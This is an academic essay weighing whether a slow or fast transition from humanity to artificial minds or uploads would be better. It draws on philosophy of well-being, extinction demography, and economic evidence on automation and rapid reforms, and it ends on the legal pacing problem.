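Not everyone will share that judgement. A book chapter also called *Well-Being and Time* defends the view that a life's value is the good in it minus the bad, and that its story matters only where it affects the person's experience. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* (2015) distinguishes two meanings of "shape". It argues that shape in the first sense can be good or bad for us at particular moments, while shape in the second sense cannot be good or bad for us at all, so we do not need a further kind of value that belongs to no moment.

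The preference for rising lives might also be a mistake. Velleman considers whether people silently reject his stipulation and imagine that the joys and miseries of age are more intense than those of childhood. He doubts it, because people who prefer the rising life would be unlikely to give that as their reason. This reply is weak, since people are unlikely to report an assumption they don't notice making.

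Another likely source of error is that we use trends to predict what comes next, as we reasonably do in ordinary life. We tend to expect 12 after a sequence that has climbed to 10, and 0 after one that has sunk to 2. The example rules out a sixth period, but it is hard to stop expecting one. It must be harder still with the history of humanity, since nobody can date its end.

The separability of times also supports adding up the value of each period. This principle holds that what one period contributes to the whole doesn't depend on what the other periods contain. If we reject it and value an unbroken rise, we have a reason to avoid any dip in the next century, but we would lose that reason if archaeologists found that the rise had already broken three thousand years ago. It's hard to believe that Bronze Age living standards bear on climate policy in this way. This kind of dependence seems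 much more natural within a single life. For example, whether a woman should finish her novel may well depend on the years she has already put into it.

### A history that nobody lives through

Velleman argues that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time and so cannot care about the order of its good and bad moments. He thinks nothing can be good in itself for a creature that cannot care about it, so one sequence of moments cannot be better *for the cow* than another. People can care about the course of their lives, which is why, on his view, the shape of a life can matter to them.

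Humanity seems closer to the cow in this respect. Individual people care about the course of history, but no single subject suffers through its early centuries and enjoys the later ones. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means, expresses doubt that many people, when pressed, think humanity is just all the humans now alive. But including the dead and the unborn still doesn't create a subject who lives through it all. So one history can at most be better than another impersonally, without being better for anyone. Masny makes this kind of claim, and supposes that a god choosing which world to create should usually pick the one that improves.

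It is also harder for later happiness to redeem earlier misery when no single subject lives through both. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) quotes a 1784 passage in which Kant claims that human reason can develop fully only in the species, over an "immense series of generations" that each pass their enlightenment to the next. On this view, the early generations work for a result that only others will see. Masny points out that people today have learned a great deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, but that it would be implausible to say this learning cancels what the victims suffered.

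This counts against very long transitions. If the change is hard on those who go through it, the middle generations of the ten-generation history bear the hardship and die before the reward. In the ten-year history, if uploads are the same people as the originals, the same people struggle and benefit, which is much more like Velleman's rising life. His argument applies directly only to changes that people can live through, so, like the argument from personal identity, it can support a transition of decades at most.

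Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an abstract and impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. People can still reasonably want the species to go on, but for local and personal reasons, because they want successors who will think about them and their work. If he is right, a transition could go badly by leaving some generation with nobody who cares what it did. Whether artificial minds could be such successors seems to matter more than how long they take to arrive.

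Knutzen takes the larger story more seriously, starting from a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who felt that it would be a shame if the human story stopped while some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science, which no individual could get far with but which generations have advanced together. Extinction would be bad partly because it would cut such work short. Yet this gives no reason to go slowly if successors carry on the work, since they might finish it sooner. If humans had to finish it themselves, there would be a reason to go slowly, but any replacement before they finished would be too early, whatever its pace.

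### Masny's alternative

Masny thinks that improvement is typically better than decline for humanity too, but argues that three influential accounts of single lives, by Slote, Kamm and Velleman, do not apply to history. Two cases are evidence against giving extra weight to late goods or to improvement itself. In the first, which Masny adapts from Johann Frick, humans live like mayflies, and each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next one hatches. Over time, storms and earthquakes become either rarer, which makes lives better, or more frequent, which makes them worse. In the second, culture stays the same for thousands of years while people's food becomes either tastier or blander. Masny finds the improving and declining versions equally good in each case, which seems right.

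Velleman's appeal to meaning can explain these cases, but Masny thinks it can't explain others. Suppose one society becomes more equal because it finds, by chance, resources that happen to help the poorest. Another starts out equal and loses its equality through neglect. Neither society learns from its mistakes or sees its efforts rewarded, but the second history still seems worse, because people failed to preserve something valuable.

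Masny builds a general account on this, in which the shape of history matters only when it involves handing on and sustaining valuable parts of culture, such as languages, artworks, shared projects and relations of equality. Failing to sustain them is bad in itself, and declining histories usually contain more such failures. The account relies on the claim that people have a special reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could have something better. That reason can be outweighed, so Masny can regret some of what the Industrial Revolution destroyed and still judge the revolution good overall.

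Masny's account gives only limited support to slow transitions. In a transition over ten generations, a language can die because each generation of parents teaches a little less of it. In a ten-year upload, the people who speak the language are still there at the end and can go on speaking it, unless they lose interest. Keeping a culture going for three more centuries doesn't count in favor of the slow transition either, because Masny denies that success in conserving something is good in itself. If the culture is neglected and lost in both transitions, the failure seems equally great, even though it happens later in the slow one.

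Masny also borrows Samuel Scheffler's point that a culture survives only by changing. A slow transition could leave more room for such change, with each generation reworking what it inherits. This is probably the best reason in the debate about shape for going slowly. It depends on what people do with the time, though, and even three centuries would not help if they were indifferent to what they inherited.

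### A steep rise is also a rise

Comparing histories with equal sums also hides the usual disadvantage of going slowly. The late jump adds up to 30 only because it stays at 2 for three periods, which makes the transition late as well as quick. If the quick transition starts at once and reaches the same final level as the steady rise, it runs 2, 10, 10, 10, 10 and sums to 42. Anyone who still prefers the steady rise must think its shape is worth more than 12 units, or two fifths of its total.

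Over a long enough period, the difference in shape almost disappears. If we drew the billion-year future from the earlier example of Ord's curve on a sheet one metre wide, a 500-year rise would take up half a thousandth of a millimetre, and a ten-year rise a fiftieth of that. Both would look like a vertical line at the left edge, followed by a flat one. Anyone who wanted to judge the shape of the transition by itself would need a reason for ignoring the rest of history, since the point of looking at shape was to judge the whole.

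One of Masny's cases seems to favour patience. Humanity discovers Compound X, an irreplaceable resource that greatly improves life everywhere but will eventually run out. People can use most of it now, so that life peaks early and then gets worse, or they can phase it in, so that life improves steadily until the end of human history. Masny recommends the steady course, and compares Compound X to the fossil fuels, fertile soils and stable climate that people are using up today. But the quick course is worse here because of the decline that follows the peak. The same reasoning would favour a slower transition to artificial minds if a fast one used up something their civilisation needed in order to last, but not if they could stay at the level they reached.

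## How fast could humanity be replaced without killing or coercing anyone?

Comparing fast and slow paths can give the impression that any speed is possible. But people who are already alive take time to die, which limits how quickly humanity can disappear if nobody kills them or turns them into something else. If every birth stopped tomorrow, the last of today's newborns would die in roughly 115 to 120 years, assuming they live no longer than the oldest people do now. Better medicine would make the minimum longer. (The limit doesn't apply to a handover of power, which humans would survive.)

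### How long dying out takes

A gentler fall in births takes much longer. If women have one child each on average, every generation is about half the size of the one before. Eight billion is a little less than 2³³, so it takes about 33 halvings to get down to one person, or 1,000 years with 30 years between generations. If women have f children each, the number of generations is

n = log(8 × 10⁹) / log(2/f).

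This treats two children per woman as the level that keeps a population steady, although the real figure is nearer 2.1.

Taiwan's fertility rate fell to 0.695 children per woman in 2025, which a planning official there called the lowest in the world, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *今年台灣新生兒估跌破10萬人 生育率全球墊底* (2026). If fertility worldwide fell to this rate and stayed there, each generation would be about a third as large as the last, and humanity would die out in about 22 generations, or 650 years.

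The decline would start more slowly than this suggests, because older people live on when births fall. Taiwan's planners expect the population to drop from 23.19 million to 12.15 million by 2075, a loss of nearly half in half a century. Such projections could be wrong in either direction, and there is no reason to expect any fertility rate to hold for 22 generations. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's birth rate projections 'too optimistic,' minister concedes* (2026) reported that Taiwan had 107,812 births in 2025, about 18,000 fewer than the government's worst case. South Korea's fertility rate, however, rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.8 in 2025.

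Even the 120-year minimum requires everybody to stop having children immediately. If 99 per cent of people stopped and the remaining 80 million averaged three children per woman, their descendants would number eight billion within about 350 years.

The only peaceful way to go faster is to convert living people who agree to it. But if nobody may convert before turning 18, converting everyone takes at least 18 years from the last human birth, even if all agree. So in the ten-year history from the opening, parents must have decided for their younger children.

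A very fast replacement is therefore good evidence of wrongdoing. If humanity is gone in forty years and most people refused conversion, somebody killed them. We can infer much less from a slow replacement, since the imagined regime that sterilised a few more families each year took three centuries. A sterilising drug secretly added to the world's water would take the same 120 years as a free decision to stop having children, but only the drug would be an outrage. Whether people were coerced matters most morally, and speed matters mainly as evidence of coercion.

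Speed could still matter even if humanity ends voluntarily. Neither an ending over 120 years nor one over 1,000 years would violate anyone's rights, but the hardship would fall on different people.

### Benatar on the last people

Benatar discusses this problem under the heading of phased extinction in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He believes that coming into existence is always a serious harm, so he would like humanity to die out by having no more children rather than by killing. He thinks the path to extinction is a harder problem for his view than extinction itself. When births fall very fast, too few young adults are left to support the old. A population can also become too small in absolute terms. If Adam and Eve are the only people alive, Eve has no human company once Adam dies.

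The final generation suffers most, because its hopes for the future go unfulfilled and there are no younger people to grow food, run hospitals or bury the dead. Benatar compares a world where births continue at about 75 per cent of replacement with one where they stop immediately. The new people in the first world make life less bad for those already alive, but in his view they are harmed by being born.

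The table adds some arithmetic to this comparison. Except for the 120 years in the first row, it assumes that women have their children at 30 and that everyone dies at 90.

| Children per woman | Years until one person is left | People aged 60–90 for each person aged 30–60 | People born after the change, compared with one generation today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 120 | nobody under 60 is left after 60 years | none |
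| 0.695 | about 650 | 2.9 | half as many |
| 1 | about 1,000 | 2 | as many |
| 1.5 (75 per cent of replacement) | about 2,400 | 1.3 | three times as many |

A slower population decline makes old age easier, but it requires more births. Whether the extra births are bad depends on what one thinks of ordinary lives. Most people would consider them neutral or good, but Benatar considers each one a serious harm.

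Benatar thinks it plausible that we should choose whichever path minimises total harm. Suppose women have one child each for ten generations, after which births stop. The final generation is about a thousandth the size of today's, but nearly a whole present-day generation's worth of people is born along the way. If an immediate stop would hurt mainly the youngest people now alive, phasing it in reduces total harm only if being among the last people adds more suffering than an entire ordinary life contains. If births were instead held at 75 per cent of replacement, being among the last would have to add about three times that much suffering. Benatar is unsure that the last people would suffer more than many people in every generation already do. If they would not, his view favours stopping at once.

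Benatar also considers a rights view, on which it may be wrong to create people who will suffer in order to spare ourselves the same suffering, even if they are fewer than us. A strict version rules out any phased extinction, while a looser one allows it if it reduces harm enough. He doesn't claim to know whether the real world meets either condition, but he prefers extinction within a few generations to extinction after innumerable more.

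Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that Benatar treats the final population as a single block, when some of its members would suffer far more than others. This seems right, and the averages in the table also leave out differences between regions. The UN-based figures in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026) range from 0.70 children per woman in Macao to seven in Chad, so some regions would run out of young workers centuries before others.

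If machines could farm and nurse, the last people wouldn't need a younger generation to look after them. That would remove most of the practical case for a gradual decline, though the last people's hopes for the future would be a separate matter.

### Would successors be enough?

In *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early, but no more people are born. Scheffler conjectures that many people would lose confidence in the value of what they do. This is surprising, because people carry on quite well knowing that they and everyone they love will die. If he is right, much of what people value depends on the existence of strangers who aren't yet born.

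Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, finds it plausible that most people would be less motivated, though she thinks James goes too far in suggesting that they would lose all pleasures. The evidence is weak, since it consists of people's guesses about how they would react, and people often underestimate how well they adapt to misfortune.

We can test how much successors matter by adding artificial minds to the infertility story. A mathematician might recover her motivation if they would read her proofs and build on them. A cancer researcher probably would not, because artificial minds don't get cancer. Someone who wanted grandchildren, or who teaches a religious tradition meant for human families, might not see the machines as a substitute. It also matters whether the successors are conscious, because minds that experience nothing could hardly count as an audience.

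Successors could also make human work unnecessary, even as they give it the future readers it lacks in the plain infertility story. The mathematician may be glad that someone will read her proof, and then learn that the machines would have found it in a second. A slow transition helps with this only if, for much of it, humans can still contribute something their successors lack.

A slow decline has a much clearer advantage in the number of people it affects. Suppose people lose heart only when humanity's end is less than ten generations, or about 300 years, away. If births stopped today, everyone alive would lose heart, whereas in the thousand-year decline only about a thousand people would, because the last ten generations would be that small. Earlier generations would still see schools close and towns empty, but they would have human successors.

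### Which complaints count?

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people might suffer pain or death, and existing people might suffer psychologically. She accepts only the last two, because on her contractualist view a reason to reject a principle must concern its effect on an actual person, not a merely possible one. The loss of civilisation therefore matters only through its effect on people who care about it.

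Lost projects therefore belong in the same category as distress. A researcher who gives up because nobody will benefit from her work has a personal complaint, even if nobody has a complaint about the loss of science as such. In her thesis, Finneron-Burns adds that such a complaint can count even if not everyone shares it. She also argues that sterilising people painlessly and without their knowledge would still wrong them, because it overrides their choice about having children. Her exception for extinction that everyone freely accepts is therefore narrow, and she struggles to imagine a real policy that would qualify.

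A voluntary end to humanity is hard to imagine partly because of the youngest people. The last human to die would have been a baby when births stopped, too young to consent. But girls born just before then could have children until they were about 45, so the ending would be voluntary only if they also decided not to.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) disputes the assumption that merely possible people have no claims. If such people could complain of never being born, a slower decline would prevent some of these complaints by allowing more people to be born, but most would remain.

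### Spreading the loss or concentrating it

A thousand-year decline spreads moderate losses over more than thirty generations, while an immediate stop to births puts a severe loss on one. If only total harm matters, the slow decline is better when sparing people from being among the last prevents more harm than the decline causes along the way. Someone who gives extra weight to severe suffering has a further reason to prefer the slow decline. If happy lives also count as good, the extra births favour it too, unless successors would make better use of the same resources.

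The slow decline is harder to defend to a contractualist who compares complaints one person at a time, because making the last generation tiny does not weaken any member's complaint. Its members might even have stronger complaints than the last people after an immediate stop, most of whom chose to have no children. Finneron-Burns argues in her thesis that people can object to a principle that leaves them with bad lives even if they owe their existence to it. So the last people in the slow decline could object that their ancestors created them to staff hospitals but left nobody to staff the hospitals they would need. A strict person-affecting view would not support their objection to being created for this purpose, because they would not otherwise have existed.

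On the equivalence view, the better ending is the one with less suffering and fewer early deaths. The result changes if humanity is valuable in itself, an idea Frick (2017) examines in *On the survival of humanity*. The slow decline then has the advantage that humans exist for nearly nine centuries longer.

### When nobody decides

The most likely peaceful route to extinction is one that nobody decides on. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, 136 countries and territories now have fertility below 2.1 children per woman, up from four in 1950, and demographers attribute the decline to contraception, longer schooling for women, later marriage, housing costs and economic uncertainty. If artificial companions made family life seem like too much trouble, and fertility settled at Taiwan's level everywhere, humanity would eventually die out through the free choices of individual couples.

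Benatar would welcome the result, though not the motives. An equivalence theorist would object only to any distress that came with it. Anyone who thinks humanity is valuable in itself would see a great loss, even if everyone chose freely. On Finneron-Burns's view, the couples do nothing wrong, since nobody has to create a child just because it would have a good life. But if a company designed its companions to keep people from finding partners, or a government let homes become too expensive for families, people who wanted children and never had them would have a complaint against that company or government.

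Falling birth rates are hard to reverse without putting pressure on people. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that South Korea spent nearly 270 billion dollars over sixteen years on encouraging births without stopping the decline, although its fertility has risen slightly since. China now pays parents of small children, and since January 2026 it has also taxed condoms at 13 per cent. A government determined to keep humanity going could end up violating people's rights, even if the replacement it was trying to prevent would not have violated any.

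## Do rapid economic transitions harm people more than slow ones?

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the rate of economic change can matter as much as its direction. His example was the English enclosures, in which landowners fenced off land that villagers had farmed or grazed in common and often turned it over to sheep. Polanyi accepted that enclosure brought economic improvement in the long run, but he defended the Tudor and early Stuart monarchs who obstructed it, because they slowed it enough for many displaced villagers to find another living. Scholars of international political economy rarely take up this part of his work, according to CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025).

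For Polanyi, the harm depends on how fast a change comes compared with how fast people can adjust to it, so even a change that takes a long time can do harm. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* quotes him on the nineteenth century, when an "almost miraculous improvement" in production came with "a catastrophic dislocation of the lives of the common people". Industrialisation took generations, but it still hurt people who could not adjust within their own lifetimes.

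Testing his claim properly would require two countries that made the same change at different speeds but were otherwise alike, and such pairs are rare in history.

### Privatisation and death after communism

The collapse of communism came closer than most events to a test of whether speed matters, because many countries left the same economic system within a few years and sold off their state firms at different speeds. Adult death rates rose in most of the European ones in the early 1990s, but much more in some than in others. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) investigated whether mass privatisation could explain the differences. According to Medical Xpress (2009), it compared the timing and extent of mass privatisation with death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in 25 countries. According to KHPG's *Privatisation raised death rate*,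 the comparison covered 1989 to 2002, and mass privatisation meant transferring at least a quarter of large state-owned enterprises to private owners in two years.

Mass privatisation was associated with a short-term rise of 12.8 per cent in these men's death rates (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7). If 1,000 in every 100,000 men would otherwise have died in a year, that means 128 more deaths. Using the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's privatisation index instead, the rise was 7.8 per cent. Stuckler and colleagues suggest unemployment as one link, since mass privatisation was also associated with a 56 per cent rise in male unemployment. Many state employers had provided health and social care, so men who lost their jobs often lost that care too.

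The link was weaker in countries where more people belonged to a social organisation. Where over 45 per cent did, the estimated rise was 3.4 per cent and no longer statistically significant, but the confidence interval reached 12.3 per cent, so privatisation could still have been harmful there. This pattern fits Polanyi's idea that change at the same speed does more damage where people have less to fall back on.

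The two-year threshold makes speed part of the measure but does not isolate its effect. Governments that privatised a quarter of their large firms in two years may also have privatised more in total, chosen the new owners differently, or had less control over their countries to begin with. Failing hospitals or cheaper alcohol could have killed men in the same places at the same time. The study adjusted for other influences on death rates, but 25 countries are too few to separate many causes.

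Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010) reanalysed the same data in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* and challenged the finding. The two teams disagree so sharply over one dataset that the result probably depends a good deal on statistical choices. The proposed link through unemployment is easier to test, because economists can compare privatised firms with similar firms that remained state-owned. If the privatised firms shed no more workers, privatisation can't have raised male mortality by putting men out of work.

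Even if the 12.8 per cent figure is right, it covers only the short term. A slower programme might have prevented the extra deaths or just spread them over more years. Defenders of rapid reform usually argue that delay would have kept people in failing firms for longer, under governments that could no longer pay for hospitals. To settle this, researchers would have to count deaths under both the fast and slow programmes until the slow one had finished.

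### How slowly workers move

Studies of American workers avoid the problem of a collapsing state and follow individuals instead of whole countries. Nils Lehr of the International Monetary Fund and Pascual Restrepo of Yale summarise two. In the first, David Autor and colleagues used social security records to compare people who worked in 1991 in industries later exposed to Chinese imports with people whose industries faced less competition. Between 1992 and 2007, a worker in an average exposed industry lost about half a year's earnings in total relative to a worker in an unexposed one, or roughly 3 per cent of earnings a year. In the second, Guido Matias Cortes found that people who held routine jobs in 1985, such as clerks and production workers, had wages 16 per cent lower by 2007 than if their pay had kept pace with that of similar workers in other occupations.

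Both studies compare workers who faced a change with workers who largely escaped it, so they show how much the change hurt but not whether a slower change would have hurt less. They do show how slowly people adjust, because the losses would have been much smaller if workers had moved easily into other jobs. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) uses these losses to estimate that only 1.8 per cent of workers a year moved out of the jobs hit by Chinese imports, and 2.7 per cent out of the routine jobs that machines took over.

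At those rates, half the affected workers would take 39 and 26 years respectively to leave. Young people can start their careers elsewhere, and Lehr and Restrepo assume that a new generation replaces 2 per cent of workers a year, which shortens those times to 18 and 15 years. At 2.7 per cent a year, a clerk of 45 has only about a 42 per cent chance of moving to other work by the age of 65, even though governments would consider a twenty-year transition slow.

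### Why a temporary tax can help

Lehr and Restrepo then work out what a government should do about a technology that will eventually make everyone better off but hurts some people first. In their model, workers live on "islands" that each represent a kind of job. A machine arrives that can do the work on some islands, and it gets cheaper over time. Workers there compete with it, so their wages fall to match its cost. Real wages on the other islands rise, so people there can buy more. Each year, a small share of the affected workers moves to another island.

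Suppose a machine does for 70 cents what a worker used to do for a dollar. The worker can then earn no more than 70 cents for that work. If the government puts a 10 per cent tax on the machine, its cost and the worker's wage both rise to 77 cents. The government divides the revenue equally among everyone. The tax also causes waste, because some employers now use people for work that machines could do more cheaply.

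A small enough tax of this kind always does more good than harm if an extra dollar helps the affected workers more than it helps other people. The benefit of moving income to them grows in proportion to the tax, while the waste grows with its square, so halving the tax halves the benefit but cuts the waste to a quarter.

The best tax rate is a sum with one term for each group of workers. The term for the affected workers is

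(W / M) × g × e,

where W is the total wages they still earn in the old jobs, M is spending on the machines, g is how much more an extra dollar is worth to them than to the average person, and e is the percentage by which their wages fall when the use of machines rises by 1 per cent. Lehr and Restrepo assume that money matters more to people who have less of it, in such a way that a dollar is worth about 23 per cent more to someone who consumes 10 per cent less than the average.

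In an invented example, wages in the affected jobs come to 100 billion dollars, spending on machines is 50 billion, g is 0.23 and e is 0.15. The term is then 2 × 0.23 × 0.15, or about 7 per cent. Twenty years later, half the wages have gone and spending on machines has doubled. Even with g and e unchanged, the term falls to 1.7 per cent. The tax should fade because it helps fewer and fewer people while it falls on more and more machines. It should fade faster still if workers who expect protection stay in their trade instead of learning another.

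One objection is that the government could give the affected workers money instead. Lehr and Restrepo agree that this would be better if officials could identify those workers. In practice, it is hard to tell who lost a job to a machine and who lost one for an ordinary reason. The US programme for workers displaced by trade paid out less than one extra cent for every dollar of income they lost to trade.

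Lehr and Restrepo (2022) recommended taxes of 10 to 15 per cent, but their 2024 revision lowers this to 5 to 10 per cent for both automation and Chinese imports. The initial rates still range from 6 to 16 per cent, depending on how far workers can save, borrow and share risks. If workers can save and borrow, the best tax starts higher and fades sooner. If they can't, it follows the path of their incomes. Nobody has reliable data on how much the affected households cut their spending, so the rates depend on assumptions about saving, and I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

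The trade figures also show that workers can gain on average while a few lose heavily. Without a tax, Chinese imports leave the affected workers worse off by the equivalent of 10 to 12 per cent of their consumption, and other workers gain about 0.6 per cent. Since the losers are only 1.6 per cent of the workforce, the simple average is a gain of about 0.4 per cent. Someone who adds up welfare will welcome the imports at full speed, while a contractualist, who compares individual complaints, will consider the furniture maker's complaint serious.

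Lehr and Restrepo also calculate that if the technology itself had advanced 50 per cent more slowly, welfare would have been 0.42 per cent lower in the case of automation and 0.05 per cent lower in the case of Chinese imports, even with no taxes. Slower invention protects wages, as a tax does, but it raises no money to share out and leaves everyone with worse machines. Once the best taxes are in place, faster invention always helps, because a government can copy the slower path by taxing the machines more.

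Advance notice can provide some of the benefits of a slower transition. If workers can save, the best policy in the model delays the transition more than it slows it, holding the machines back almost entirely for four or five years so that people can build up savings and look for other work before their wages fall.

Colombia's trade reform shows why governments sometimes choose to move quickly. The country cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 per cent between 1990 and 1992, and wages fell for workers in the industries that lost protection. Lehr and Restrepo's model implies that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place in 2000. The actual speed would have been justified only if workers changed industries at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and the estimated rate is 3 per cent. But the government had dropped its original plan for a gradual reform because it feared that firms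 wouldn't believe in it and that opponents would stop it halfway. The model leaves out the risk that a slow reform is never finished, which may be a worse outcome than a painful reform that is completed.

### When everyone needs a new job at once

Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, comes closest to isolating speed, though only in theory. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) holds the final level of automation fixed and changes only how quickly firms reach it. If a is the share of the eventual automation that has already happened, it grows at the rate

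da/dt = κ a (1 − a),

which is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again at the end. A higher κ means faster adoption. The same number of people lose their jobs at any speed, but the peak rate at which they lose them is κ/4 of the affected jobs per year. The table applies this formula to several durations.

| Time for automation to go from 10 to 90 per cent complete | Affected jobs lost per year at the peak |
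|---|---|
| 5 years | 22 per cent |
| 10 years | 11 per cent |
| 20 years | 5.5 per cent |
| 50 years | 2.2 per cent |
| 500 years | 0.2 per cent |

If careers last 45 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.2 per cent of workers retire each year. A change that takes fifty years could therefore happen almost entirely through retirement rather than job losses. A similar limit applies to how fast humanity could die out peacefully, though lives last longer than careers. Stretching a transition from fifty years to five hundred would do little more to protect jobs.

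In Levy Yeyati's model, when firms automate quickly, displaced workers have to queue for retraining, which can take only so many people at a time. As the queue grows and wages in the remaining jobs fall, some workers give up looking for work and never return. Faster automation makes more people give up, even though the final level of automation is the same. Levy Yeyati concludes that firms automate too quickly because no firm pays for lengthening the queue. The best speed rises when retraining improves.

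This seems to conflict with the finding that slower progress would have lowered welfare. One reason is that Levy Yeyati models slowing the use of machines, as a tax does, rather than their invention. The deeper disagreement is about whether the harm is permanent. In Lehr and Restrepo's island model, every worker, or a worker's successor, eventually reaches a better job, while Levy Yeyati assumes that people who give up never return to the labour market. If many of them would return when wages recovered, his case for slowing down would be much weaker.

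Levy Yeyati's historical example doesn't settle the question. When Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913 and 1914, output per worker tripled within eighteen months, and annual turnover reached 370 percent. He takes the turnover as a sign that the change came faster than Detroit's workers could adjust. But workers may have quit because they disliked the work and could easily find other jobs, rather than because they had given up.

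Another argument for speed is that if regulators learn about AI's harms only by seeing it in use, faster adoption will generally reveal those harms sooner (Gans, 2025, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*).

### What has AI done to jobs so far?

The best-known evidence on AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, and compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It finds no widespread loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

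Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them.

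Critics offered other explanations when the first version of the study appeared in 2025. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues now test this by comparing young people's employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The gap is 17.9 percentage points, or 17.8 after allowing for sensitivity to interest rates. Allowing instead for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it much more, to 9.1 points. Adding interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, which is not statistically significant.

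That could mean that something else is going wrong for young graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. In the second case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to distinguish using the payroll data. Exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

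SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so any earlier fall in hiring must have had another cause. A study of California by Hyman and colleagues, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so reduced hiring may not fully explain the fall in employment.

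These studies compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, and none compares fast adoption with slow adoption of the same technology. They suggest that AI can improve much faster than employment changes, at least for the first three and a half years. They also give reason to doubt that a transition is gentle if it happens through retirement. An occupation that stops hiring can shrink for decades without any dismissals, and its older members may hardly notice, but the change is as abrupt as a factory closing for a graduate who has just spent four years training for it.

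### If there is nowhere else to go

In all these cases, people lost one kind of work while other kinds remained. A weaver's daughter could work in a factory, and a clerk could retrain as a nurse. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a slower transition helps because it gives workers time to move to jobs that machines don't do. If machines can do every job, wages everywhere fall to the cost of a machine, and a slower transition gives people more years of decent pay but their wages still end up just as low.

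The argument for letting the tax fade would then fail too, because it depends on the affected workers moving on, and in a full replacement they never could. People would need a lasting income that did not depend on their work, such as a permanent share of what the machines produce. With that income, even a very fast transition might do little economic harm. It might still take away the standing and purpose that people get from work, and it isn't clear that any payment could replace those.

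The evidence is also limited to short periods. The privatisations took about two years, and the longest study of workers ran from 1985 to 2007. This evidence may help someone choose between a transition of five years and one of fifty, but it is almost no help in choosing between fifty years and five hundred.

The clearest lesson of economic transitions for the ten-year history from the opening is that financial pressure can undermine consent. Everyone in that history chooses to upload, but uploaded minds would probably be cheap to run, and people who had not yet uploaded would have to compete with them for work. These people's wages would fall towards the cost of a digital worker. By the sixth year, a woman who wanted more time to decide might upload because she could no longer pay her rent. A temporary tax on digital labour, paid out to those still undecided, would make it easier for her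 to wait.

In the ten-generation history, the pressure is on parents, who may buy implants for their children because those without them struggle to find work. Each new implant gives a smaller advantage than a complete upload would, so a family loses less by refusing it. But a family that keeps refusing falls further behind with every generation, and by the fifth its children may be unable to find paid work.

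## How fast can laws and institutions absorb technological change?

A tax on digital labour would help people who are still deciding whether to upload, but only if a legislature passed it before their money ran out. Legislatures often take years to pass a law, and agencies need more years to enforce it. When technology changes faster than law and institutions can respond, legal scholars call the resulting gap the pacing problem. If this gap is the main danger of a fast transition, slowness is good as a means of giving institutions time to respond, and how much of it we need depends on how quickly they work.

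### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that machines and other material things usually change first, while laws and customs catch up later. He called this delay cultural lag. One of his examples was industrial accidents. American factories injured growing numbers of workers from about 1870, but courts kept applying rules suited to small workshops, which usually required an injured worker to prove that the employer was at fault. Most states passed compensation laws only after 1910, so for some forty years the losses fell on injured workers and their families.

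David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to regulate a technology early. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Speed makes this dilemma worse. If an implant damages memory only after five years of use, nobody can observe the damage sooner. By then, one person in a hundred might have the implant in a slow transition, but nearly everybody might have it in a fast one.

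Gary Marchant and colleagues popularised the term "pacing problem" in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. They blamed laws written as though technology stood still, and legislatures, agencies and courts that were becoming slower to adapt. According to Lawfare, many American AI bills have the first problem, because their definitions of AI may not cover future models.

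### Why the response takes so long

To deal with a new harm, institutions have to notice it, gather evidence, agree on a response, pass a law, build the capacity to apply it, and enforce it. With the harmful implant, doctors first have to see a pattern among patients who forget things for many reasons. Researchers then compare users with non-users, and politicians argue over whether to ban the implant or add a warning. After the vote, an agency must hire people who understand implants, and the manufacturer may challenge its first decisions in court.

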